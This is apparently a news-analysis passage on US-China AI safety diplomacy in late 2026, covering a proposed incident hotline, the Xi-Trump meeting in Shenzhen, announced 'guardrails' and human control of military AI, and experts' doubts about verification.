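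Stephen Wu, an investor, told AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that what the channel would cover depended on whether the text defined an incident and "who sits at each end". A stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash would each need different officials on the line. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, shared Xiao's worry about accidents because it was unclear how one government would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not deliberate. For the same reason, a hotline can't verify a halt. The official who answers can only give assurances, and the other side would still need inspectors or records to check them.

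Xi and Trump discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen coordination against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes no figure, deadline or limit. A Euronews headline (2026) from the same day reported that Trump rejected global AI regulation. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". Trump's two positions are compatible if he wants a private arrangement with Xi but no worldwide rules. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says that neither the content of the guardrails nor a date for negotiating them had been announced.

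Bessent said later that both presidents also wanted people involved in any military decision. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it. Bessent stressed that the agreement would not stop either country from seeking a technological advantage.

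There seem to be no reports of a separate November session of the dialogue, so the Shenzhen meeting may have been the promised exchange. In Hong Kong at the start of December, Gong Ke was still urging the governments to put the incident channel into practice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead, but called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, before their trade truce was to expire on 10 January 2027.
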